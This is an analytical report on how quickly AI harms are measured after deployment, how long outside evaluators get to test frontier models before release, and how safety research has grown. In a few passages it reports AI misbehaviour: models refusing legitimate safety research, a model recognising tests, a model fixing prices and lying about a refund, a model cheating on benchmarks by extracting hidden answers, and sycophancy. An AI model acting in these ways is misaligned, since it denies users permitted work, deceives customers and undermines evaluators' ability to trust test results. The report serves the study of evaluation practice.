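Developers sometimes test a model for social harms but publish the results long after its release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test) in seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outsiders' studies by searching for tests in those categories, while a developer scored zero for each category it left out.

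Of the developers' own results, 191 (13%) came after release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 to software developers without a report and published the model's fairness results 1.5 years later. Google and the French company Mistral published figures on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large between about six months and 1.5 years after release. The late reports tended to be more thorough, but by then many customers had already chosen a model.

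Reuel and colleagues call these findings preliminary because they have little data on late results. The 13% figure for late results may also be too low. They count 1,302 results at release, exactly 186 reports multiplied by seven categories, so the total seems to include every case in which a developer reported nothing. Leaving those cases out would raise the share of late results. The data also omit results that developers never published and results that came out after the search ended in October 2025.

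L₁ should use the earliest study from anyone because outsiders can publish before the developer does. By mid-2023, they had published bias tests of GPT-3.5, while OpenAI's customers were still waiting for the company's own. How much testing developers do before release is a separate question.

### The intervals compared

The table measures each delay from the first deployment that could cause the harm, listed in the second column. Wide use starts with ChatGPT's launch, except for dependence, because Replika already had millions of users. "By" marks the latest possible date for the tenth study. Companies don't announce every change, so some first fixes may have come earlier.

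| Risk | Counted from | First warning | First measurement | Tenth study | First fix | Measured before wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and biased text | GPT-2, February 2019 | November 2017 (−1.2 years) | September 2019 (0.6 years) | By May 2021 (2.2 years) | January 2022, toxicity only (3.0 years) | Yes, by 3.2 years |
| Leaked training data | GPT-2, February 2019 | November 2017 (−1.2 years) | December 2020 (1.8 years) | By May 2023 (4.3 years) | December 2023 (4.8 years) | Yes, by 2.0 years |
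| Hidden instructions | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | September 2022 (−0.4 years) | February 2023 (16 days) | No dated count | July 2024 (1.4 years) | No, but before agents |
| Flattery | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2021 (−1 year) | December 2022 (19 days) | By September 2024 (1.8 years) | April 2025 (2.4 years) | No, 19 days after |
| Emotional dependence | Replika, November 2017 | 1976, about ELIZA (−41 years) | December 2022 (5.1 years) | By August 2026 (8.8 years) | August 2025, in ChatGPT (7.8 years) | No |
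| Delusions | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2023 (0.7 years) | April 2025 (2.4 years) | Not by September 2026 (over 3.8 years) | August 2025 (2.7 years) | No |

Research on bias offers the closest comparison with the older technologies. Researchers took 8 to 12 years to measure racial differences in facial recognition, 12 years to measure bias in Google Translate's pronouns and 20 years to compare recommendations for different groups of users. They took about seven months to measure bias in GPT-2. They measured hidden instructions and flattery within three weeks. Among the earlier cases, only the Netflix study was as quick.

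Most of the delay in addressing sycophancy came after researchers first measured it. OpenAI released its sycophantic update 28 months after Perez and colleagues' study, and only then began to test for the problem before each release. By comparison, the companies tested in *Gender Shades* released improved programs within about seven months.

Research was slowest on dependence and delusions, which nobody can measure from a chatbot's answers alone. Social media feeds pose the same problem, and researchers still dispute their effects on teenagers. Even these delays look short compared with those for recommender systems, but language models are also much newer. If GPT-2 caused a harm in 2019 and researchers took twelve years to first measure it, that harm would not enter the table until 2031.

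## How much safety testing is done before a language model is released?

Developers test language models for many harms before release. Research on those harms therefore comes before deployment, which makes the delay negative. The tests don't change the delay for harms they don't measure. For example, OpenAI did not test for flattery before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

Outsiders normally learn the results of safety testing on the day of release, when the developer publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. If the delay is measured by publication date, it is therefore about zero for the harms in the card. But some customers start using the model earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 partners who tried the model on real work before its release, and under a strict definition, deployment began with them.

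### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the safety testing themselves. They run standard sets of questions and tasks, and they pay people to try to provoke harmful answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for ways past its safeguards against bioweapons. Over ten days and about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 possible ways. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information practically useful for making a weapon, and that its monitoring software would have blocked all three.

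Governments also test models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests that the American and British AI safety institutes (the latter now called the AI Security Institute) ran together before that model's release in October 2024. Among the independent evaluators, METR assesses whether models could act dangerously on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

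These outsiders depend on the developers for access. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. This requirement did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Readers also have to take much of a system card on trust. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, a problem Simula considered common across the industry. The card did include the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula objected that Anthropic had put such findings beneath a reassuring headline.

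### How long outside testers get

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks (roughly, severe, large-scale harms) and most testing methods. The passage appears in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that was made with an AI model and then spot-checked. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

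CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All the releases in the table below predate enforcement, and the first three also predate the code.

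The figures for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from system cards and evaluators' own publications. The rest come from passages that miclchen quotes from such documents. The last column gives each window in weekdays, using exact dates where available.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Window | Weekdays (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
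| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | 11 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | FAR.AI | 1 week | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
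| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

None of these windows reaches 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5. According to miclchen's timeline, METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The length of even a well-documented window can be uncertain. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks.

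Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testers with extra time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Longer testing periods also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Twenty days may be more than a tester needs to rerun an existing test on a slightly improved model, and Charnock and colleagues accept that basic access might be enough for a minor update.

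Short testing periods also limit what testers examine. In its three days with Claude Opus 4.6, the UK institute concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and did not test other routes to harm. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and did not systematically check whether a determined user could get round its safeguards. OpenAI published the system card on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended, so a longer test need not have delayed the release, although it would have left OpenAI less time to act on the findings.

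For some risks, testing in the weeks before release is too late. METR pointed out that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model. A company's own staff can use a model for months before the public does, and someone could steal it during that time.

### An evaluator that gave no verdict

Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic printed Apollo's explanation in the system card, along with a statement that the work was not evidence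 for or against the model, and said it still wanted outside testing.

Lack of time was therefore only part of the problem. The UK institute did report results on the same model, and found no sabotage. But Opus 4.6 may have recognised tests without saying so. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, but when the institute asked it to classify a single interaction, it recognised a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

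### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February, and said there that it had done its safety testing before the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the release. Before the first card appeared, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

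If both companies' accounts are accurate, only publication was late. Customers still used the products for about three weeks before they could see the results, a far shorter wait than for GPT-3.5's fairness results.

Some models are released without their own system card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticized OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They later added a correction because the Pro versions appear to be the same models with more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI had released them without separate cards since at least o3-pro.

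OpenAI has described its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. It tests Pro separately where it thinks Pro's extra computing power could affect the risk. Relying on these proxies is reasonable for a model's habits, such as how it responds to a user in distress. It is less reasonable for dangerous abilities, which extra computing power can increase. OpenAI tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology for that reason.

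Outside checks can also arrive after release. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is dated six days after the model's release, and METR's review of the report came out on 12 March, 35 days after the release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology before OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations on 26 June 2026, but tested its safeguards only afterwards. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

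On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The tests affected the release decision, as Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking to release widely. It gave the model to selected technology companies so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar models. The card came out at the same time as this limited deployment, but before anyone else could use the model.

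### Do the windows show a trend?

Testing time varies by evaluator. METR's testing period grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that, according to METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, OpenAI had given testers much more access to GPT-5 than usual. This makes GPT-5 a poor end point for a trend.

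Ten windows are also too few to support a firm conclusion, because companies choose which ones to disclose. Many models had outside testing of unknown length, and those cases could reverse either pattern. Outside testing has continued since the last window in the table. Anthropic reports that the UK institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 5, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR and SecureBio did not give the length of their access in their published summaries on GPT-5.6 Sol.

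The number of days spent testing is a crude measure of effort. In its one week of testing, FAR.AI spent 80 hours trying to break GPT-5's safeguards. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5, in addition to the automated tests.

### Can a test find a harm that nobody has described?

Standard tests are poorly suited to finding unanticipated harms, because someone has to decide in advance what to ask and which answers count as harmful. Once researchers have described a harm, though, developers can quickly adopt a test for it. By September 2025, five months after Moore and colleagues' study of chatbots and delusions, Anthropic was using a hand-written test of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to people with delusions or severe mental illness, and reported the results in the system card.

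Testers find more unexpected problems when they don't follow a fixed script. The UK institute noticed that two earlier Claude models often refused to help with legitimate safety research, although Anthropic's staff had not found this a problem in their work. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and wrote a test for them. The refusal rate on that test fell from around 60% to 14% with Opus 4.6, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6 on the institute's own tasks.

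Other problems were found by accident. Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business to see how much money it could make, and found that the model fixed prices with competitors and lied to a customer about a refund. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profit, so the result doesn't show how often it would behave this way in ordinary use.

Rare harms are difficult to find even when testers know what to look for. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it:

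1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and 500 million people each have one conversation in the first week after release, about 50,000 of them will get that answer. Testers who run 50,000 automated conversations have a more than 99% chance of encountering it, but they or their software still have to recognise it as dangerous.

Models can also make a familiar test unreliable by cheating. METR usually estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert takes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden answers, that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

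Even the EU code's standard of 20 business days is too short for some studies of users. Repeating OpenAI and MIT's 28-day experiment on emotional reliance before a release would take all of that time, leaving none to analyse the results.

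## Is safety research growing faster than AI and its recorded harms?

A field can grow quickly and still be slow to study each new harm. In 2006, when few people studied the harms of recommender systems, two computer scientists took only 16 days to show how Netflix's data exposed its customers. By 2025 leading conferences were accepting more than a thousand safety papers a year, yet only a handful of studies examined chatbots and delusions. More papers shorten the delay to first measurement only if some of them cover harms that nobody has measured. Growth in the number of papers is more likely to shorten the delay to sustained research, because ten studies of the same harm should accumulate faster in a large field.

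### Counting the papers

Three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. It used a narrow definition of safety that centres on highly capable systems, and put papers on bias and ordinary reliability in other classes.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
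|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 total covers only two of the three conferences, so it is not comparable with earlier totals. The share of papers about safety is roughly comparable, because it is similar at all three conferences. That share rose 25-fold in seven years, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine safety papers. If the language model had missed five more that year, the true increase would be 16-fold.

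The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found much slower growth in a much larger collection. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, that the yearly number grew by 312%, and that safety made up about 2% of AI research.

The two counts differ partly because ETO's count stops at 2023, just before the steepest rise at the conferences. ETO also covers English-language AI research in every field and defines safety broadly. Its *How we define AI safety* includes even research on AI systems that coordinate well with people. Many of the topics ETO includes, such as explainability and bias, were already well established by 2018, when hardly anyone was working on the safety of highly capable systems.

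Some of the growth in the narrow class may come from labeling similar work differently. Silva, whose study of ten conferences used a similar definition, counted attacks on language models as safety research but attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability research. If a researcher switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, their work would start to count as safety research even though it was not very different.

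ETO's 2% also seems to be an average over several years, so it doesn't show how much safety's share grew during that time. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, while ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety research grew 315% over the same years. If AI research grew to between two and three times its 2017 level, safety's share of it rose by between roughly 40% and 110%.

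The newest data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) run from 2019 to 2024. American researchers contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO also reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. This may be a real increase from the earlier estimate, but both totals depend on rounded percentages, and ETO has revised its underlying data since that estimate.

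Research on language models grew by 886% over those six years. Among the ten countries that published the most safety articles, only India increased its safety output faster. China's grew by 365% and America's by 66%, the slowest of the ten. Safety research, as ETO defines it, has therefore probably grown more slowly than research on language models, even if it has outpaced AI research as a whole.

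#### Counting ethics and safety together

Counting Silva's safety and ethics papers together comes closer to the definition used here, which includes work on bias and privacy. Safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Their combined share of accepted papers grew 2.4-fold, from 5.1% to 12.4%, while the share for safety papers alone grew 13-fold.

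The AI Index, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests less growth. Its *Responsible AI* (2026) used keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety at six conferences. The number of these papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of papers at the general AI conferences stayed close to 8%. Dividing the counts for all six conferences by the total number of papers from those conferences in Silva's collection gives shares of 9.0% in 2020, 11.6% in 2023 and 9.5% in 2025.

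Stanford HAI's keywords probably miss some of the newer work. They matched 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, whereas the language model, even with a narrow definition, identified 744 at just three of those conferences. So Silva's combined share is the better measure of recent growth.

| Count | Where | What it includes | Period | Growth in yearly papers | Share of AI papers |
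|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Safety of highly capable systems | 2019–2025 | 83-fold | 0.3% to 6.1% |
| Silva, safety | Ten conferences | Safety of highly capable systems | 2020–2025 | 38-fold | 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Silva, safety and ethics | Ten conferences | Also bias, privacy and accountability | 2020–2025 | 7-fold | 5.1% to 12.4% |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 2019–2025 | 4.6-fold | About 8% at general conferences |
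| Emerging Technology Observatory | English-language articles in all fields | Robustness, explainability, bias and more | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | About 2% on average |

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600. The other 500, up from 100, work on policy, governance and advocacy. Many of them do not produce research that measures harm.

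The estimate comes from a list of organisations and a guess at how many people at each work on safety. Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, counted about 18 technical staff there instead of the 10 listed. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from very advanced AI. The list also omitted many Chinese groups.

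A more basic objection is that much safety research happens outside organisations that call themselves safety organisations. From 2022 to 2025 the yearly number of conference papers on safety grew more than 15-fold, while technical staff only doubled. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had an identifiable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on a prepared list. Most of the field's growth therefore comes from people the staff estimate leaves out.

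### Incidents, use and papers over the same years

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), and 362 for 2025, up another 55%. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so figures from different editions may not match exactly.

Other records show that the total depends heavily on the counting method. The OECD's automated monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of companies reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. But among the companies that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

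Growth in AI use over the same period is harder to measure. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, but one figure isn't enough to calculate a yearly growth rate. ChatGPT's user counts are a rough substitute. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Since weekly users are also monthly users, the number of monthly users grew at least eightfold.

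| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, narrow definition, three conferences | 101 | 744 | 7.4-fold |
| Responsible AI papers, Stanford HAI, six conferences | 992 | 1,521 | 1.5-fold |
| All papers, three conferences | 6,619 | 12,249 | 1.9-fold |
| Full-time safety staff | About 560 (interpolated from 2022) | 1,100 | 2.0-fold |
| Recorded incidents | 149 | 362 | 2.4-fold |
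| ChatGPT users | 100 million | Over 800 million | At least 8-fold |

Whether safety research grew faster than incidents depends on which papers count as safety research. Under the narrow definition, the number of papers per incident rose from 0.7 in 2023 to 2.1 in 2025. Under Stanford HAI's definition, it fell from 6.7 to 4.2, although HAI's keywords probably understate the recent growth in research.

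Neither ratio shows whether there is enough research, because one paper may address the cause of a thousand incidents or of none. Comparing papers and incidents from the same year is also a problem, because a paper accepted in 2025 often describes work that began in 2024, before many of the incidents in the 2025 total had happened.

Safety research also has to address the kinds of harm being recorded. More research on the inner workings of language models, for example, would do little for victims of fraud, and two of the three 2025 incidents that Stanford HAI describes in detail were frauds. In one, criminals used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him. In the other, scammers copied the website of a bankrupt American fabric retailer and took payments for goods that never arrived.

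### What the new papers study

Interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model, is the largest topic among the 2,328 safety papers from the three conferences, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws, has 286. Only three papers are mainly about biological risks.

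Silva found a similar concentration, with interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training making up 72% of the safety papers in the study. Only 1.3% covered four topics close to the catastrophic risks that many safety researchers worry about: controlling untrustworthy models, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. Conference papers give an incomplete picture because much safety work appears only in preprints, workshop papers and company reports.

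Nearly all the evidence in these papers comes from models rather than people. About 94% of Silva's safety papers used automated measurements, and about 1% studied human participants. Only 0.8% of the safety papers (about 17 over six years) drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers (about 200). These figures are based on abstracts, so they miss evidence reported only in the main text.

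The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups hardly changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Because the field grew, the number of these papers still rose from about 17 to almost 230.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers in their collection, not just the 1,178 on safety and reliability, for words linked to high-risk uses and behaviour. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Universities received credit for 53 papers on misinformation and companies for 8. On persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, universities received credit for 16 and companies for 6. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to block harmful content.

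None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. OpenAI and MIT published their experiment on emotional reliance in March 2025, the last month of the collection, so the search may have come slightly too early. The keyword list was also short and could easily have missed relevant studies. It included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "dependence" or "loneliness".

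Research on protecting AI systems during use is also scarce. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimated, based on paper titles at the same three conferences, that there were 8 to 12 times as many papers on making models safe through training as on safeguards during use, such as permission checks and output filters.

Part of the reason may be that few organisations collect the data academics need. A study cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring them after release.

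### Does early research prevent later harm?

Researchers who work on models before release can reply that preventing harm is better than studying it quickly afterward. If a training method stops a model from giving dangerous advice, there will be no incident to record. One improvement can also protect the users of every later model. For example, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it made GPT-3 produce less toxic text by training it further on people's ratings. On this view, a shortage of papers on deployed systems could partly reflect successful prevention.

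The growth figures are compatible with that reply. Recorded incidents rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025 while ChatGPT's users increased at least eightfold, so recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 70%. But many incidents involve other systems, including facial recognition and deepfakes. The fall could also mean that the database's editors and the journalists they rely on could not keep up with new incidents. Newspapers may stop reporting a type of chatbot error once it is familiar.

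People also have to know about a harm before they can prevent it, and the kind of training that made GPT-3 less toxic can also reward flattery. Safety work before release is most useful for harms that are visible in a model's answers, such as toxic text or instructions for making a weapon. It is much less useful for emotional dependence, which develops over weeks of use.

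## Is the delay getting shorter?

Researchers now measure some harms much sooner after deployment than they used to, especially those visible in a system's output. Part of this improvement may be an illusion, because harms that take a long time to find in the newest systems have not been found yet. Even when the delay is shorter in years, more people may be exposed to a system, or more new models released, before the research appears.

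### The four technologies side by side

Each delay in the table starts at the first deployment that could cause the harm, such as Amazon's recommendations in 1998 or GPT-2 in 2019. "Bias" means worse results for some groups of people than for others.

| Milestone | Recommender systems | Facial recognition | Machine translation | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning, all harms | −4 to 10 years | 4 days | 7.9 years | −41 to 0.7 years |
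| First measurement, bias | 20 years | 2.1 years (sex), 8.4 years (race) | 12.4 years | 0.6 years |
| First measurement, all harms | −0.2 to 20 years | 0.9 to 8.4 years | 0.7 to 12.4 years | 16 days to 5.1 years |
| Tenth study, bias | No count | 14.6 years | 13 years | By 2.2 years |
| First fix, all harms | Under a month to 11 years | 17.5 years (face analysis) | 12.6 years | 1.4 to 7.8 years |
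| From first measurement to first fix | 3.4 to 5.4 years | 7 months (face analysis) | 3 months | 4 months to 3 years |

The delay before warnings shows no clear trend. Critics were already quick to warn about recommender systems and facial recognition, so this delay had little room to shrink. The first measurement of bias and the tenth study of it came much sooner for language models than for the three older technologies. But these delays did not shrink steadily across those three, so the trend depends almost entirely on language models.

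Another possible explanation is that a wave of interest in bias around 2018 prompted the studies of all three technologies, and the delay is shortest for language models mainly because they arrived last. Researchers first compared recommendations for different groups in February 2018, counted the pronouns in Google Translate's output that September and tested GPT-2 in September 2019. These studies appeared within 19 months of one another, although the technologies had come into use over more than two decades. If this explanation is right, the short delay for language models does not mean that researchers will be equally quick to study a kind of harm that nobody is yet interested in.

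Fixes also come sooner after deployment for language models than for facial recognition or translation, but only because researchers measure the harms sooner. There is no sign that companies now act faster on a published result. Once researchers had measured a harm in language models, the median wait for a fix was about 2.3 years across the six harms with known dates. Google and the makers of face-analysis programs took less than a year, while Netflix and YouTube took longer.

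### Why recent delays look short

Suppose that every new system has three harms, and that researchers always study them after 2, 5 and 8 years. An analyst who collects all the known delays in 2026 gets these results:

| System deployed in | Years in use by 2026 | Delays known so far | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 2, 5 and 8 years | 5 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 2 and 5 years | 3.5 years |
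| 2023 | 3 | 2 years | 2 years |

The mean delay between a system's deployment and the safety research on it falls from 5 years to 2 for the 2023 system, although researchers are no faster than before. The mean is lower because the slower studies of that system have not been published yet. It will also reach 5 years, but not until 2031.

Statisticians call this truncation, and it is a familiar problem in medicine. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that if researchers include only patients whose stay has ended, recent patients enter the data only if their stay was short. The error is worse when cases are growing quickly, because more of them are recent, and it matters most when researchers want to know how stays have changed over time. Both conditions apply to research on AI harms. Even in epidemiology, studies of delays rarely handle truncation correctly, according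 to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*.

One remedy is to choose a cut-off no longer than the newest system has been in use, and to ignore longer delays for every system. With a three-year cut-off in the example, only the two-year delays count, so the mean is two years for all three systems and the false trend disappears.

However, the mean delay among harms studied before a cut-off can miss a real change. In the example, it would still be 2 years if researchers began to study nine in ten harms before the cut-off instead of one in three. The share of harms studied before the cut-off is therefore more informative, and here it is one third for every system. A cut-off also discards all later data, which the Kaplan–Meier estimate would use.

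A three-year cut-off suits the real cases, because the most recent deployment among them, Bing's chatbot, dates from February 2023. Researchers measured five of the six language-model harms within three years, all except emotional dependence. They measured four of the 13 harms from older technologies in that time: false alarms and lower accuracy for women in facial recognition, the loss of privacy from Netflix's data, and invented text in neural translation. Counting facial recognition from its wide use in about 2010 would raise the four only to five, because researchers had already compared racial groups by then.

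The improvement therefore remains after the correction, but the evidence for it is thin. These 19 harms are not a random sample, and people have had much less time to notice the harms of language models. If language models have ten more harms that have gone unnoticed for at least three years, the share measured in time would be 5 in 16, about the same as for the older technologies. The delay has probably shortened for harms that a researcher can test by typing in a prompt. Dependence took five years to measure, so it gives no reason to think the delay has also shortened for harms that develop in users.

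### More people in less time

The delay can fall while exposure, the person-years of use before the research appears, rises. Researchers first tested machine translation on medical records about four years after Google Translate launched, and first tested how chatbots respond to delusions 2.4 years after ChatGPT launched.

If Google Translate's users grew steadily from its launch to the 200 million it reported in 2012, it had accumulated about 270 million person-years of use by the time of the medical test. The same assumption of steady growth gives about 600 million for ChatGPT. Total use was therefore more than twice as large, even though the delay was 40% shorter. Both figures are probably too high, since most growth tends to come late. The comparison is only about the scale of use, because few of these people were translating medical records or suffering from delusions.

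By October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, who together accumulate 270 million person-years of use in about four months. If a new feature reached all of them at once, researchers would have to measure its harms within about four months to keep total exposure no higher than Google Translate's was after four years. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have taken up AI in general faster than they took up the personal computer.

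Exposure has not grown for every harm. Researchers measured bias and training data leakage in GPT-2 before ChatGPT existed, when few people used language models. Because more people use them now, the timing of safety research has a larger effect on how many people are exposed to a harm.

### More models in less time

The time since a chatbot's release can also understate how outdated a study of it is. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes calendar distance, the time since a model's release, from generational distance, the number and scale of the releases since then. For example, two models can both be 200 days old when one has had three successors and the other none.

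The pace of releases strongly affects how outdated a study is by the time it is finished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. No model beat GPT-4's score in the ten months after its release in March 2023. In the ten months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, six models in turn set a new record. Some of the gains were tiny (GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.29 points), but the last of the six scored almost 12 points above GPT-5. A ten-month study of GPT-4 that began at its release would therefore still have described the best model available when it ended, while the same study of GPT-5 would have described a clearly outdated one.

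Gabashvili found that in publications evaluating language models, the median age of the newest model covered rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. But from 2025 to 2026, the share of publications that came out after their model's successor rose from 91.9% to 97.0%. The slowest publications also got slower, and by 2026 the newest model was more than 1,048 days old in a quarter of all publications.

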